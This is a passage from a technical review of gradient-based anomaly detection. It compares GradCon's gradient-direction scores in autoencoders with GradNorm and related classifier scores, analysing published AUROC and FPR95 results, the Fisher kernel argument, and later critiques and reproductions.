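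The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length. In the two-pixel autoencoder discussed earlier, the gradients at (2, 0.1) and (2, 1) point in the same direction, so the gradient loss is the same for both, even though the second image lies ten times as far from the normal ones. Only the reconstruction error in the combined score would differ between them.

If training uses plain gradient descent, the running average points from the current weights back toward the starting weights. Each step subtracts the gradient times a step size $\eta$, so after $k$ steps the past gradients add up to $(w_0 - w_k)/\eta$, where $w_0$ are the starting weights and $w_k$ the current ones. If a new image's gradient aligns with the average, fitting the image would move the weights further in the direction training has already moved them, and otherwise it would move them in a different direction. This holds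 only approximately for GradCon, because it uses Adam, which rescales each weight's steps.

### Gradient loss against reconstruction error on CIFAR-10

In the main experiments, the encoder and decoder each have four convolutional layers, and the encoder compresses each image into 576 numbers. Kwon and colleagues ran the one-against-the-rest test on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of normal images and anomalies. The table gives the AUROC of a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error, of the gradient loss in an autoencoder trained with the penalty, and of the combined score.

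| Normal class | Reconstruction error, plain autoencoder | Gradient loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.682 | 0.752 | 0.760 |
| Car | 0.353 | 0.619 | 0.598 |
| Bird | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.648 |
| Cat | 0.587 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| Deer | 0.669 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Dog | 0.613 | 0.591 | 0.603 |
| Frog | 0.495 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Horse | 0.498 | 0.576 | 0.567 |
| Ship | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.784 |
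| Truck | 0.390 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| Average | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.664 |

Reconstruction error does worse than chance on the class "car". Its AUROC of 0.353 means that in about 65% of pairs of a car and an anomaly, the network trained on cars copied the anomaly more accurately. This is probably because cars have many sharp edges, whereas a plane against an empty sky is easy for almost any autoencoder to copy. Bouman and Heskes warn about this unwanted copying of anomalies.

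The gradient loss raises the AUROC for cars to 0.619. Reversing the order of the reconstruction errors would have given 0.647, but nobody could know to reverse it without examples of anomalies. With the gradient loss, the AUROC is above chance for all ten classes, so no reversal is needed.

About four-fifths of the gradient loss's total improvement over reconstruction error comes from cars, trucks and frogs, three classes on which reconstruction error does worse than chance. On the six classes where reconstruction error beats chance, it averages 0.650 and the gradient loss averages 0.671, though the gradient loss does slightly worse on birds, cats and dogs. Compared with using the gradient loss alone, combining the two scores raises the average on those six classes to 0.686 but lowers it on the other four from 0.647 to 0.632. Adding reconstruction error therefore helps where it works, but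 a user who can't tell in advance whether it will work gains almost nothing overall.

Even the gradient loss, the better of the two scores, separates normal from anomalous images poorly. In their supplement, Kwon and colleagues pool the scores from all ten classes and report that the histograms for normal and anomalous images overlap by 76.5% with the gradient loss and 88.9% with reconstruction error.

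They also tried the penalty on a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution. A VAE provides another forward-pass score, the latent loss, which measures how far an image's code is from that Gaussian. The latent loss reached 0.583 on CIFAR-10, and the gradient loss of a VAE trained with the penalty reached 0.647.

Kwon and colleagues argue from these experiments that constraining gradients interferes less with reconstruction than constraining codes does. The gradient penalty lowered the AUROC of the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error only from 0.564 to 0.554, whereas the AUROC of the VAE's reconstruction error was 0.526. But the VAE also used a different reconstruction loss, binary cross-entropy instead of squared error, so its lower figure may have little to do with the constraint on the codes. Adding the gradient penalty to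 the VAE also lowered the AUROC of its latent loss from 0.583 to 0.550.

### Other datasets, layers and cost

GradCon's 0.664 on CIFAR-10 narrowly beat OCGAN, an adversarially trained detector that scored 0.657. The weight $\beta$ matters little to this result, since the supplement shows the combined score staying ahead of OCGAN for every tested $\beta$ above about $1.67\alpha$. Even kernel density estimation, a classical method without a neural network, beat the plain autoencoder by a wide margin, scoring 0.610.

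The easier datasets leave less room for improvement. On MNIST, GradCon averaged 0.973, just behind OCGAN and LSA, which both averaged 0.975. LSA adds a model of the code's probability distribution to an autoencoder. An ordinary VAE reached 0.970. On Fashion-MNIST, GradCon scored 0.934 and the closest competing method, GPND, scored 0.933. These differences are too small to establish a ranking.

The largest gains over reconstruction error came on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign photographs with artificial weather and camera faults. Kwon and colleagues trained on clean images and used faulty versions of the same images as anomalies. They tested eight conditions, including rain, haze, a dirty lens and blur, at five levels of severity. Averaged over the levels, the gradient loss beat the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error by 0.089 (snow) to 0.612 (rain). *Characterizing Missing Information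 in Deep Networks Using Backpropagated Gradients* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the same method, reports an average advantage of 0.361 across the dataset.

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a lead of 0.612 means that reconstruction error scored at most 0.388. In the rain test, as with cars, the plain autoencoder must therefore have copied the anomalies better than the normal images. Some faults make images easier to copy. Blur, for example, removes the fine detail that a small autoencoder struggles with. For the three mildest levels of snow, however, the reconstruction error of the autoencoder trained with the penalty scored higher than the gradient loss.

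A gradient is available at every layer, and Kwon and colleagues expected different layers to respond to different kinds of anomaly. On CIFAR-10, where anomalies differ mainly in content, the two decoder layers nearest the code were the most useful. On CURE-TSR, they used the last layer, which is closest to the pixels, to detect faults that change edges and colours.

| CURE-TSR condition | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
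|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| Exposure | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.891 |
| Snow | 0.677 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.693 | 0.702 |

The last layer performs better than the two middle ones in every row. But the first layer, which is farthest from the pixels, performs better than the last for dirty lenses and exposure, so the evidence that the layers have clearly separate roles is weak. There is stronger evidence that averaging over all the layers works better than using any single layer. Because GradCon computes a separate cosine for each layer, a layer with very large gradients can't dominate the others. That risk also matters for layer-wise gradient norms.

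GradCon was smaller and faster than more elaborate detectors. It had 230,721 parameters, compared with 6.3 million for AnoGAN, 6.8 million for GPND and 13.7 million for LSA. On Fashion-MNIST it took 3.08 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.72 for GPND. These comparisons don't measure how much computation the backward pass adds to a plain autoencoder, which someone choosing between gradient loss and reconstruction error would want to know.

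### Gradients without the penalty

Every gradient score in the CIFAR-10 experiment comes from a network trained with the penalty, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives one for the plain autoencoder. The experiment therefore compares reconstruction error with gradients that training has shaped for anomaly detection, and it doesn't show how well an ordinary network's gradients would do.

The closest evidence is in a companion paper, *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, in which Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) took gradients from ordinary VAEs. They first trained one on the digit 5 and measured the length of the gradient at the decoder's first layer. This length separated 5s from other digits better than the reconstruction error or the latent loss did, which supports, at least in this case, the idea that unfamiliar images produce longer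 gradients.

For the main experiment, they used the whole gradient vector. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the gradients of normal images from those of the same images with random noise added, the noisy copies standing in for anomalies. Two more classifiers of the same design received the reconstruction errors, pixel by pixel, and the parts of the latent loss. Their average AUROCs on real anomalies were:

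| Input to the classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction errors | 0.230 | 0.818 | 0.542 |
| Latent loss | 0.718 | 0.741 | 0.562 |
| Gradients | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.582 |

The MNIST column exaggerates the benefit of gradients. A VAE without any such classifier scored 0.970 on MNIST in the GradCon paper, so the 0.230 is due more to the classifier than to reconstruction error. A classifier trained to spot noise learns little about what a wrong digit looks like, and Kwon and colleagues suspect that the noisy images didn't help it draw a tight boundary around the normal ones.

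On CIFAR-10, ordinary gradients reached only 0.582. The GradCon paper reports almost exactly the same score for an ordinary VAE's latent loss, which needs no backward pass, and 0.647 for the gradient loss in a VAE trained with the penalty. The penalty probably explains much of the gap between 0.582 and 0.647, but the two experiments also turn gradients into scores differently. A clean test would have measured the cosine in the same autoencoder trained with and without the penalty.

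### The Fisher kernel argument

The theoretical case for GradCon treats the decoder as a probability model. Given a code $z$, the decoder assigns the image a Gaussian density centred on the copy, so the squared error again serves as a surprisal. Let $U(x) = \nabla_\phi \log p(x \mid z)$ be the log-likelihood gradient and $F$ the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher kernel of two images is

$$K(x, x') = U(x)^{T} F^{-1}\, U(x') .$$

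The kernel of an image with itself has the form of Rao's statistic. For two different images, the kernel measures similarity as an inner product, which is large when both gradients are long and point the same way.

Kwon and colleagues nevertheless require the kernel to be larger between training data and anomalies than between training data and normal test images. In their conference slides, they call the kernel a distance and want it to be much larger for anomalies. GradCon does the opposite, because it gives high scores to images whose gradients are less similar to the training average.

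Anomalies can have both the larger kernel that the theory requires and the lower cosine that the method requires if their gradients are much longer than normal ones. For example, if $F$ is the identity matrix and the reference gradient has length 1, a normal gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 gives a kernel of 0.8, while an anomalous gradient of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 gives a kernel of 2. The anomaly's kernel is larger only because its gradient is long, and the cosine divides that length out. On this reading, the argument supports a score based on gradient length, which GradCon doesn't use.

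There is a further difficulty if the network has reached a minimum of its training loss. The training gradients then add up to zero, so the average kernel between a new image and the training images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} K(x_j, x) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(x_j)\right)^{T} F^{-1}\,U(x) = 0 .$$

This is true of every new image, normal or anomalous. On average, neither group can have the larger kernel.

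One repair is to turn the kernel into a distance, $D^2 = K(x,x) + K(x',x') - 2K(x,x')$, which shrinks as the similarity grows. An anomaly would then be far from the training data if its gradient were long or pointed in a different direction, which fits GradCon's practice better. This argument must still assume that normal gradients lie close together. GradCon's penalty is meant to make them do so, so the method's success depends on the training, and the Fisher kernel gives it little independent support.

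Kwon and colleagues also offer a geometric picture, in which the images that the autoencoder can produce form a surface. Gradients from normal images lie along this surface, and gradients from anomalous images are at right angles to it. The picture helps explain why direction might matter, but it is informal, because a parameter gradient describes a change in the weights, not a movement in the space of images.

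### Direction or size

Dauncey and colleagues object to GradCon in particular, arguing that the gradients of normal data near a minimum vary too widely in direction to serve as a reference. They also point out that the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero over a model's own samples, which would leave no average direction to compare with.

Part of the objection's mathematics doesn't carry over directly to an autoencoder. The average gradient over samples is exactly zero for a model that assigns a density to the whole image, but GradCon's decoder assigns a density given a code, which the encoder computes from the image under test. That leaves the claim about the minimum, and large networks often stop some way short of one.

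GradCon's reference also includes the gradients from every training step, not just the last ones. Early gradients tend to be large and consistent, so the reference can have a definite direction even if the final gradients nearly cancel. The objection then is that the gradients of new normal images may not line up with that reference. If their directions were random, their cosines with it would be tiny. The decoder's first layer has 65,536 weights, and cosines between random directions in that many dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.004.

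The penalty is the obvious answer to this doubt, since it trains the gradients to line up. There is a limit to how far it can succeed at a minimum of the reconstruction error. Let $g_j$ be the gradient for training image $j$ and $c_j$ its cosine with the reference. If the gradients add up to zero, so do their components along the reference:

$$\sum_{j} \|g_j\|\, c_j = 0 .$$

The cosines can still be mostly positive if the few opposed gradients are long. With nine gradients of length 1 and cosine 0.5, and one of length 9 and cosine −0.5, the products of length and cosine sum to zero, but the average cosine is 0.4. The gradients can't all align at a minimum, though, because one small change to the weights would then improve the copy of every training image.

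The other possibility is that the penalty keeps the network slightly away from the minimum of the reconstruction error. Where the combined loss $J$ stops falling, the average gradient of the reconstruction error equals $-\alpha$ times the gradient of the penalty, which may not be zero. Alignment would then slightly reduce reconstruction accuracy. The small drop in reconstruction AUROC from 0.564 to 0.554 is compatible with this, though AUROC doesn't measure accuracy directly.

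A mismatch between training and testing may also weaken the alignment. Training normally uses the average gradient over a batch of images, which varies less than the gradient of a single image. A network can learn to align its batch gradients while the single-image gradients used for detection remain scattered.

The results are consistent with both positions. An average AUROC of 0.661 shows that gradient direction carries some information about anomalies in a network trained to align its gradients. Dauncey and colleagues' objection is about networks trained in the ordinary way, and Kwon and colleagues report no cosine scores for those. The companion paper can't settle the matter because its classifiers received whole gradient vectors and could use both direction and size.

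### Independent tests

Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking experiments, hosts a reproduction of the GradCon experiments that used the original code with some fixes. Its average on CIFAR-10 was 0.616 in one run and 0.621 in another, compared with the published 0.664. Both figures exceed the published 0.564 for a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error, but they are lower than those of several methods that GradCon outperformed in the paper. The scores dropped most for the classes that had contributed most to GradCon's advantage. The scores for trucks were 0.451 and 0.529, compared with 0.678 in the paper, and those for cars were 0.472 and 0.526, compared with 0.598.

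The MNIST results were further off, with averages of 0.802 and 0.799 instead of 0.973. Six digits were close to the published values, but 4, 6, 7 and 9 fell far below them, with 6 at about 0.47 instead of 0.994. The reproduction suggests the unpublished random seed might be responsible. If so, GradCon is very sensitive to its starting point. But the two runs differ by at most 0.03 on every digit, so unless they shared a seed, a difference in the code or settings is a more natural explanation.

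Schulze, Sperl and colleagues tested GradCon on ten datasets in *R2-AD2* (2022), most of them tables of numbers on subjects such as card payments and network traffic. GradCon's average score was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error. GradCon did better on MNIST (0.82 against 0.75) and on DarkNet, a collection of anonymised internet traffic (0.62 against 0.54). It did worse on the other eight, including Fashion-MNIST (0.82 against 0.86) and IDS, a test of intrusion detection (0.45 against 0.84).

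The normal data in these tests were often more varied than in the original experiments. For MNIST, the digits 0 to 3 all counted as normal. This variety may explain part of the decline, because one average gradient is a poor summary if different kinds of normal input produce gradients in different directions. Schulze and colleagues also used the same training settings across datasets wherever they could, so GradCon may not have had the settings that suit it best.

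Their own detector, R2-AD2, passes the raw gradients from three stages of the autoencoder's training to a second network, which learns to recognise anomalies from up to 100 known examples. It averaged 0.93, which suggests that gradients contain information the cosine discards. But the labelled anomalies clearly help, since DevNet averaged 0.92 with the same examples and no gradients.

GradCon has also been applied to medical images. In *Gradient-Based Severity Labeling for Biomarker Classification in OCT*, Kokilepersaud, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2022) trained a GradCon autoencoder on healthy retinal scans and used its score to rank about 60,000 unlabelled scans by how diseased they looked. They divided the ranking into 5,000 groups and trained an encoder to give scans in the same group similar features. A simple classifier on those features then detected five signs of disease with an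 average AUROC of 0.774. Ranking the scans by Mahalanobis distance instead gave almost the same result, 0.772. GradCon's practical advantage here was that its autoencoder needed only healthy scans, whereas the Mahalanobis scores came from a classifier trained on scans that an expert had graded.

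## Gradient norms in image classifiers, and whether the gradient is needed

GradCon requires a specially trained autoencoder, but many people who need an anomaly detector already have an image classifier and would rather not retrain it. A classifier's usual loss compares its output with the correct label, which is unknown for a new image and doesn't exist for a foreign one. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, instead compare the output with a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability. Their detector, GradNorm, backpropagates this loss to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. It needs no labels, foreign images or further training.

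With a uniform target, normal images should have larger gradients than anomalous ones, because a classifier is usually more confident about images like those it was trained on. The anomaly score is therefore the negative of GradNorm.

### Feature norm times distance from uniform

Let $h$ be the feature vector that enters the last layer. The layer computes the class scores $f = Wh + b$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. With $C$ classes, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ to the output:

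$$D(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c - \log C .$$

This is the cross-entropy loss minus a constant, so the backpropagated error is again the output minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \frac{1}{C} .$$

By the error-times-input rule for a single layer, the derivative for the weight $W_{ci}$ is $(p_c - 1/C)\,h_i$. The L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute derivatives, therefore splits into two factors:

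$$S(x) = \sum_{c,i}\left|p_c-\tfrac1C\right||h_i| = \|h\|_1\,\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|p_c-\tfrac1C\right| .$$

The first factor is the total size of the features. The second measures how far the output is from uniform, and half of it is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Huang and colleagues derive this factorisation and present it as an advantage, because the score combines information from the features and the output. Computing GradNorm also doesn't require backpropagation, since the forward pass produces both $h$ and $p$.

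### How the target reverses the sign

The table shows an example with a three-class classifier, one normal image and one foreign image. It gives each image's gradient norm for the uniform target and for a target that puts all the probability on the predicted class.

| | Normal image | Foreign image |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Feature norm | 10 | 6 |
| Distance from the uniform target | 1.29 | 0.13 |
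| Gradient norm, uniform target | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| Distance from the predicted label | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Gradient norm, predicted label | 0.4 | 7.2 |

With the predicted label as the target, the foreign image has the larger gradient, as expected from the argument about surprise. Both targets separate this pair, but the uniform target is more reliable. Normal images tend to have larger features, and with the uniform target they also have the larger distance, so the two factors reinforce each other. With the predicted label, normal images have the smaller distance, which counteracts the effect of their larger features.

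Suppose both images had the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) but kept their feature norms. With the uniform target, the normal image would get 9.3 and the foreign one 5.6, which is still the right order. With the predicted label, they would get 4.0 and 2.4, so the normal image would now look more anomalous.

Huang and colleagues compared the two targets on ImageNet. With the predicted label, the foreign images tended to have larger gradients, but the two groups overlapped heavily. When the foreign images were scenes from the SUN collection, switching to the uniform target reduced FPR95 by 48 percentage points, to 46.5%. With the predicted label, about 95% of the foreign images must therefore have passed as ImageNet images, no better than with a random score.

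Later descriptions of GradNorm do not always report these choices correctly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the input gradient of the loss at the predicted label, with a larger value meaning a more anomalous image. The original GradNorm uses a different target and takes the derivative with respect to the weights instead of the image. Treating larger values as more anomalous is reasonable for the predicted label, but doing so with the original GradNorm would rank the images backwards.

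### The ImageNet results of 2021

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101, a convolutional classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The foreign images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures, all from categories outside ImageNet. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.96% | 0.793 |
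| ODIN | 72.99% | 0.826 |
| Energy | 71.03% | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.69% | 0.620 |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 0.863 |

The energy score is the logarithm of $\sum_c e^{f_c}$, with a sign that depends on the convention. It indicates a normal image when at least one class score is high. ODIN softens the probabilities and normally also shifts the image slightly along its input gradient, but Huang and colleagues left out the shift on ImageNet because it didn't help.

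GradNorm beat Mahalanobis distance by 27 percentage points, but we can infer little from this about feature distances today. Mahalanobis distance scored below chance on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 0.463, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because it fits a Gaussian to each of 1,000 classes. Müller and Hein later traced much of the weakness of such distances to variation in the length of the feature vectors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares their corrected version with other scores on ImageNet models. The corrected distance was best in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the uncorrected distance was best in 6%. Even in 2021, the uncorrected distance did better than GradNorm on textures, with an FPR95 of 52.23% against 61.42%.

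GradNorm's advantage over energy was also smaller on some networks and datasets. On a second classifier, DenseNet-121, it reduced FPR95 from 51.29% to 41.00%, but AUROC rose only from 0.873 to 0.881. On small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GradNorm had the best average results, largely because it did well on house numbers and on small crops of indoor and outdoor scenes. On full scenes from Places365, it did worse than energy for both networks, with FPR95s of 57.85% against 46.48% and 88.74% against 82.55%.

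FPR95 depended heavily on which weights were included in the gradient. It was 54.70% with the last layer alone, but 69.35% with all the weights, which is barely better than energy. Taken separately, the network's four main blocks ranged from 65.07% for the block nearest the output to 74.34% for the second block. Including the earlier layers made detection worse, although one would expect them to help if the gradient measured how much the network would have to relearn to represent a foreign image.

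The choice of norm mattered just as much. The L2 norm, or ordinary length, which most other gradient detectors use, raised FPR95 to 76.83%, worse than energy. Squaring gives the largest derivatives most of the weight, so the L2 norm depends mainly on a few strong features and the most probable class. The L1 norm also reflects the many weak features and improbable classes, and Huang and colleagues give much the same explanation. However, they compared the norms on the same four collections they used for testing, and the best norm varied between collections. Changing the exponent from 1 to 0.8 lowered FPR95 on textures from 61.42% to 33.40%, but raised it on iNaturalist from 50.03% to 66.25%. A user who had to choose a norm without seeing any foreign images might not have picked the best one.

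GradNorm became less accurate as the classifiers grew. Among networks of the same family, FPR95 rose from 55.84% for the standard 101-layer model to 66.20% for one three times as wide, and AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.789. Huang and colleagues concluded that the method suits networks of moderate size.

GradNorm's score is the product of the feature norm and the output's distance from uniform, and another experiment shows what happens when the second factor barely varies. Dividing the class scores by a small number before the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class for almost every image. The distance from uniform is then almost the same for all images, so only the feature norm can rank them. With a divisor of 1/16, GradNorm's FPR95 was 70.95%, close to the 71.00% from the feature norm alone. The distance from uniform alone gave 73.18%.

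### Scores without a backward pass

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if GradNorm is a feature norm times a property of the output, the gradient may be only a roundabout way of combining two quantities that are already available. They compared seven gradient scores with scores computed directly from the features and the output.

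One of the seven was their own, ExGrad. GradNorm in effect averages the gradients for all the possible labels and then takes the norm. ExGrad takes the norm for each label first and then averages the norms, weighting each label by the classifier's own probability for it. For label $k$, the absolute derivatives of $\log p_k$ with respect to the class scores add up to $2(1-p_k)$, so for the last layer

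$$S_{EG}(x) = 2\,\|h\|_1\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(1-p_k) .$$

The sum is large when the classifier is uncertain, so a large ExGrad indicates a foreign image. In the three-class example, the normal image scores 0.8 and the foreign one 7.9. As with the predicted label, the feature norm narrows the gap between normal and foreign images.

The same algebra clarifies two of the other scores in the comparison. If the norms are averaged with equal weights for all labels, the probabilities drop out and the last-layer score becomes

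$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} 2(1-p_k)\,\|h\|_1 = 2\left(1-\tfrac1C\right)\|h\|_1 ,$$

which ranks images by the feature norm alone. Another score averages the gradients of $\log p_k$ with the classifier's own probabilities and takes the norm afterwards. That average is $\sum_k \nabla p_k = \nabla 1 = 0$ for every image, for the same reason that the log-likelihood gradient averages zero over a model's own samples. The AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.741 that Igoe and colleagues report for it must come from rounding errors or from the way they estimated the average. It was the weakest score in their comparison, but its weakness is no evidence about gradients.

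The first set of tests used ready-made classifiers for MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each classifier was tested with the other two datasets as foreign images, which makes six pairings. The second set used the same ImageNet network and foreign images as Huang and colleagues. The table gives average AUROCs for the last-layer versions. The ImageNet figure for the feature norm alone comes from Huang and colleagues.

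| Score | Six small pairings | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | 0.850 | 0.747 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Feature norm × distance from uniform (GradNorm) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature norm × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |

On the small datasets, GradNorm would have done better without its feature norm. The distance from uniform scored 0.935 alone and 0.906 when multiplied by the feature norm. The sum in ExGrad also did slightly better alone, at 0.933. These margins are small compared with the variation between pairings but fairly consistent, since each output-only score beat its last-layer gradient version in five of the six pairings. GradNorm beat its output-only score when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and the foreign images were house numbers (0.995 against 0.948). The feature norm alone also reached 0.995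 on that pairing, so the advantage came from the features.

On ImageNet the feature norm is essential, and one likely reason is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, an output can be very uncertain and still be far from uniform. For example, a confident output might give one class 90% of the probability and spread the rest evenly over the other 999. A very uncertain output might spread all of its probability evenly over 100 classes. Both are about 1.80 from uniform, so in cases like this only the feature norm can separate the images.

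Even so, multiplying the feature norm by the energy score combines the two sources of information better than the gradient does. The product averages 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm, and scores higher on all four foreign collections. Igoe and colleagues then tried 48 combinations of feature norms and output scores, and the best reached 0.917. They chose it by its results on the test images, so its score shows what might be possible but isn't a fair estimate of what a user would get.

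ExGrad did badly on ImageNet, scoring 0.694. The conflict between its two factors probably explains part of this, because the feature norm matters so much there. But reversing the output term so that both factors point the same way raised the score only to 0.748, below the 0.799 that the reversed term reached alone. Igoe and colleagues could not explain this result.

### BatchGrad and the role of deeper layers

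A defender of gradients could reply that the last layer's gradients are the wrong ones to use. Lee and AlRegib, who had earlier trained a second classifier on gradient sizes, argued that an unfamiliar image requires larger updates because the network hasn't learned the features needed to represent it. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. Most of a deep network's layers extract features, so if the hypothesis is right, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar images better than gradients from the last layer alone.

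The ordinary scores gave the hypothesis little support. GradNorm averaged 0.892 on the small datasets with the whole network and 0.906 with the last layer, while ExGrad averaged 0.926 and 0.925. But Igoe and colleagues thought these scores were a poor test. A network can fit a single image to a uniform target just by changing its output for that image, without learning anything about how images relate to classes.

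They therefore designed BatchGrad, which adds one training image $x_i$ from each class, with its correct label $y_i$, to the image under test:

$$S_{BG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\left\|\nabla_w\left(\log p_Y(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\right)\right\|_1 .$$

An update that fits the new image now also has to keep the classifier correct on the other images, which should require useful features. BatchGrad averaged 0.787 with the whole network and 0.925 with the last layer. Igoe and colleagues concluded that the feature-extraction hypothesis doesn't explain why gradient scores work.

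The individual results make this a weaker argument than the averages suggest.

| Classifier trained on | Foreign images | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.505 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.502 | 0.921 |

The whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 classifier. In the other four pairings, the two versions average 0.929 and 0.928. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the whole-network version was at chance against both foreign datasets, although ExGrad had reached 0.921 and 0.918 on the same pairings using the same network's full gradient. Adding the ten training images must have destroyed information that the full gradient contained. Their gradients may have been so large in the deeper layers that the test image hardly affected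 the total.

The extra images changed very little in the last layer, where BatchGrad and ExGrad differ by at most 0.011 on any pairing. This is presumably because the classifiers already fit their training images well, so those images contribute almost no gradient. Since BatchGrad was nearly the same score as ExGrad in the last layer and failed in the other setting, neither result is a good test of whether deeper layers have to learn new features. The ordinary scores are more persuasive evidence, because whole-network gradients did no better on average on these datasets, despite taking more computation.

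The factorisation, by contrast, needs no experimental support. For any loss on a classifier's output, the last-layer gradient is a function of $h$, $p$ and the target, so backpropagation can't add information to what the forward pass supplies. This refutes Huang and colleagues' claim that GradNorm works by using information from a separate "gradient space". Beyond this, Igoe and colleagues show only that the same quantities can be combined in better ways.

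The critique doesn't settle whether the deeper gradients of a classifier are useful. These gradients depend on the activations and weights of every layer they pass through, so they can differ between two images with the same $h$ and $p$. Both groups of researchers reduced them to a single unscaled norm, which a layer with many weights or large derivatives could dominate. In the ImageNet experiment, the block nearest the output gave an FPR95 of 65.07% alone but 69.35% combined with everything else, which suggests that this happened to some extent. The experiments also don't test detectors that compare a gradient's direction with those of normal images.

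The experiments also cover only classifiers. An autoencoder has no class probabilities, and a forward-pass score such as reconstruction error can rank normal images as more anomalous than foreign ones, so a gradient could improve on it more. But the gradient may be unnecessary here too. In the two-pixel autoencoder discussed earlier, the gradient norm was the size of the code times the size of the residual, and the forward pass supplies both. A test on a real autoencoder would compare its gradient norm with the product of its reconstruction error and the size of its internal activations. For a generative model that assigns a density to each image, the simplest alternative to the gradient norm would be surprisal.

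### GradNorm in the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons suggest that GradNorm's 2021 results depended on the network. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested it on four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Its AUROC averaged 0.557, only slightly better than chance, and was 0.569 on RegNet. Some collections of foreign images were harder than those used in 2021, but they can't explain the drop, because the energy score still averaged 0.818. The best method, CADRef, which measures how an image's features differ from those typical of the predicted class, averaged 0.871.

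The factorisation may explain such failures. GradNorm works only if normal images tend to have larger features than anomalous ones and outputs further from uniform. Training for classification doesn't guarantee either, and an architecture that changes how feature sizes vary can shrink or even reverse the difference in feature size. With 1,000 classes, the difference in outputs may be too small to compensate.

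Gursoy and Mansard also tested adversarial images, which are ImageNet photographs with small changes designed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. GradNorm's AUROCs on the four classifiers ranged from 0.470 to 0.531 and averaged 0.501. These images were difficult for all the detectors. TriScore, which Gursoy and Mansard designed partly to detect them, scored between 0.621 and 0.720.

GradNorm did somewhat better in one part of *A Systematic Analysis*, which compares 22 scores on smaller datasets and identifies those statistically tied with the best in each setting. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, the leading scores for foreign images were mostly based on energy, the highest class score or the geometry of the features. On a transformer pretrained and then fine-tuned for each dataset, GradNorm was among the leading scores once, for the most distant foreign images when the normal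 data were Tiny ImageNet.

The difference between the two networks is related to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features in a well-trained classifier to cluster tightly around their mean, and of those means to align with the last layer's weights. VGG-13 showed strong collapse and the transformer much less, and gradient scores were generally more competitive when collapse was weak. This correlation comes from a limited set of networks and doesn't establish that weak collapse makes GradNorm work.

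GradNorm did better on the transformer when the researchers first projected each feature vector onto the main directions in which training images of the predicted class vary, entering four leading groups instead of one. The projection removes the part of a feature vector that is unusual for the predicted class, so it may shrink the features of foreign images more than those of normal ones. That would make the feature norm more informative. If so, the improvement again comes from the features and not from anything specific to gradients.

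One component of TriScore, called Boundary-Probe, takes the margin between the highest class score and the average of the next four, and divides it by the norm of its gradient with respect to the features. This estimates how far the features would have to move for the margin to reach zero. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm raised the average AUROC from 0.840 to 0.845 on ordinary foreign images and from 0.589 to 0.595 on adversarial images. These small gains are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists Boundary-Probe's average on ordinary foreign images as only 0.768.

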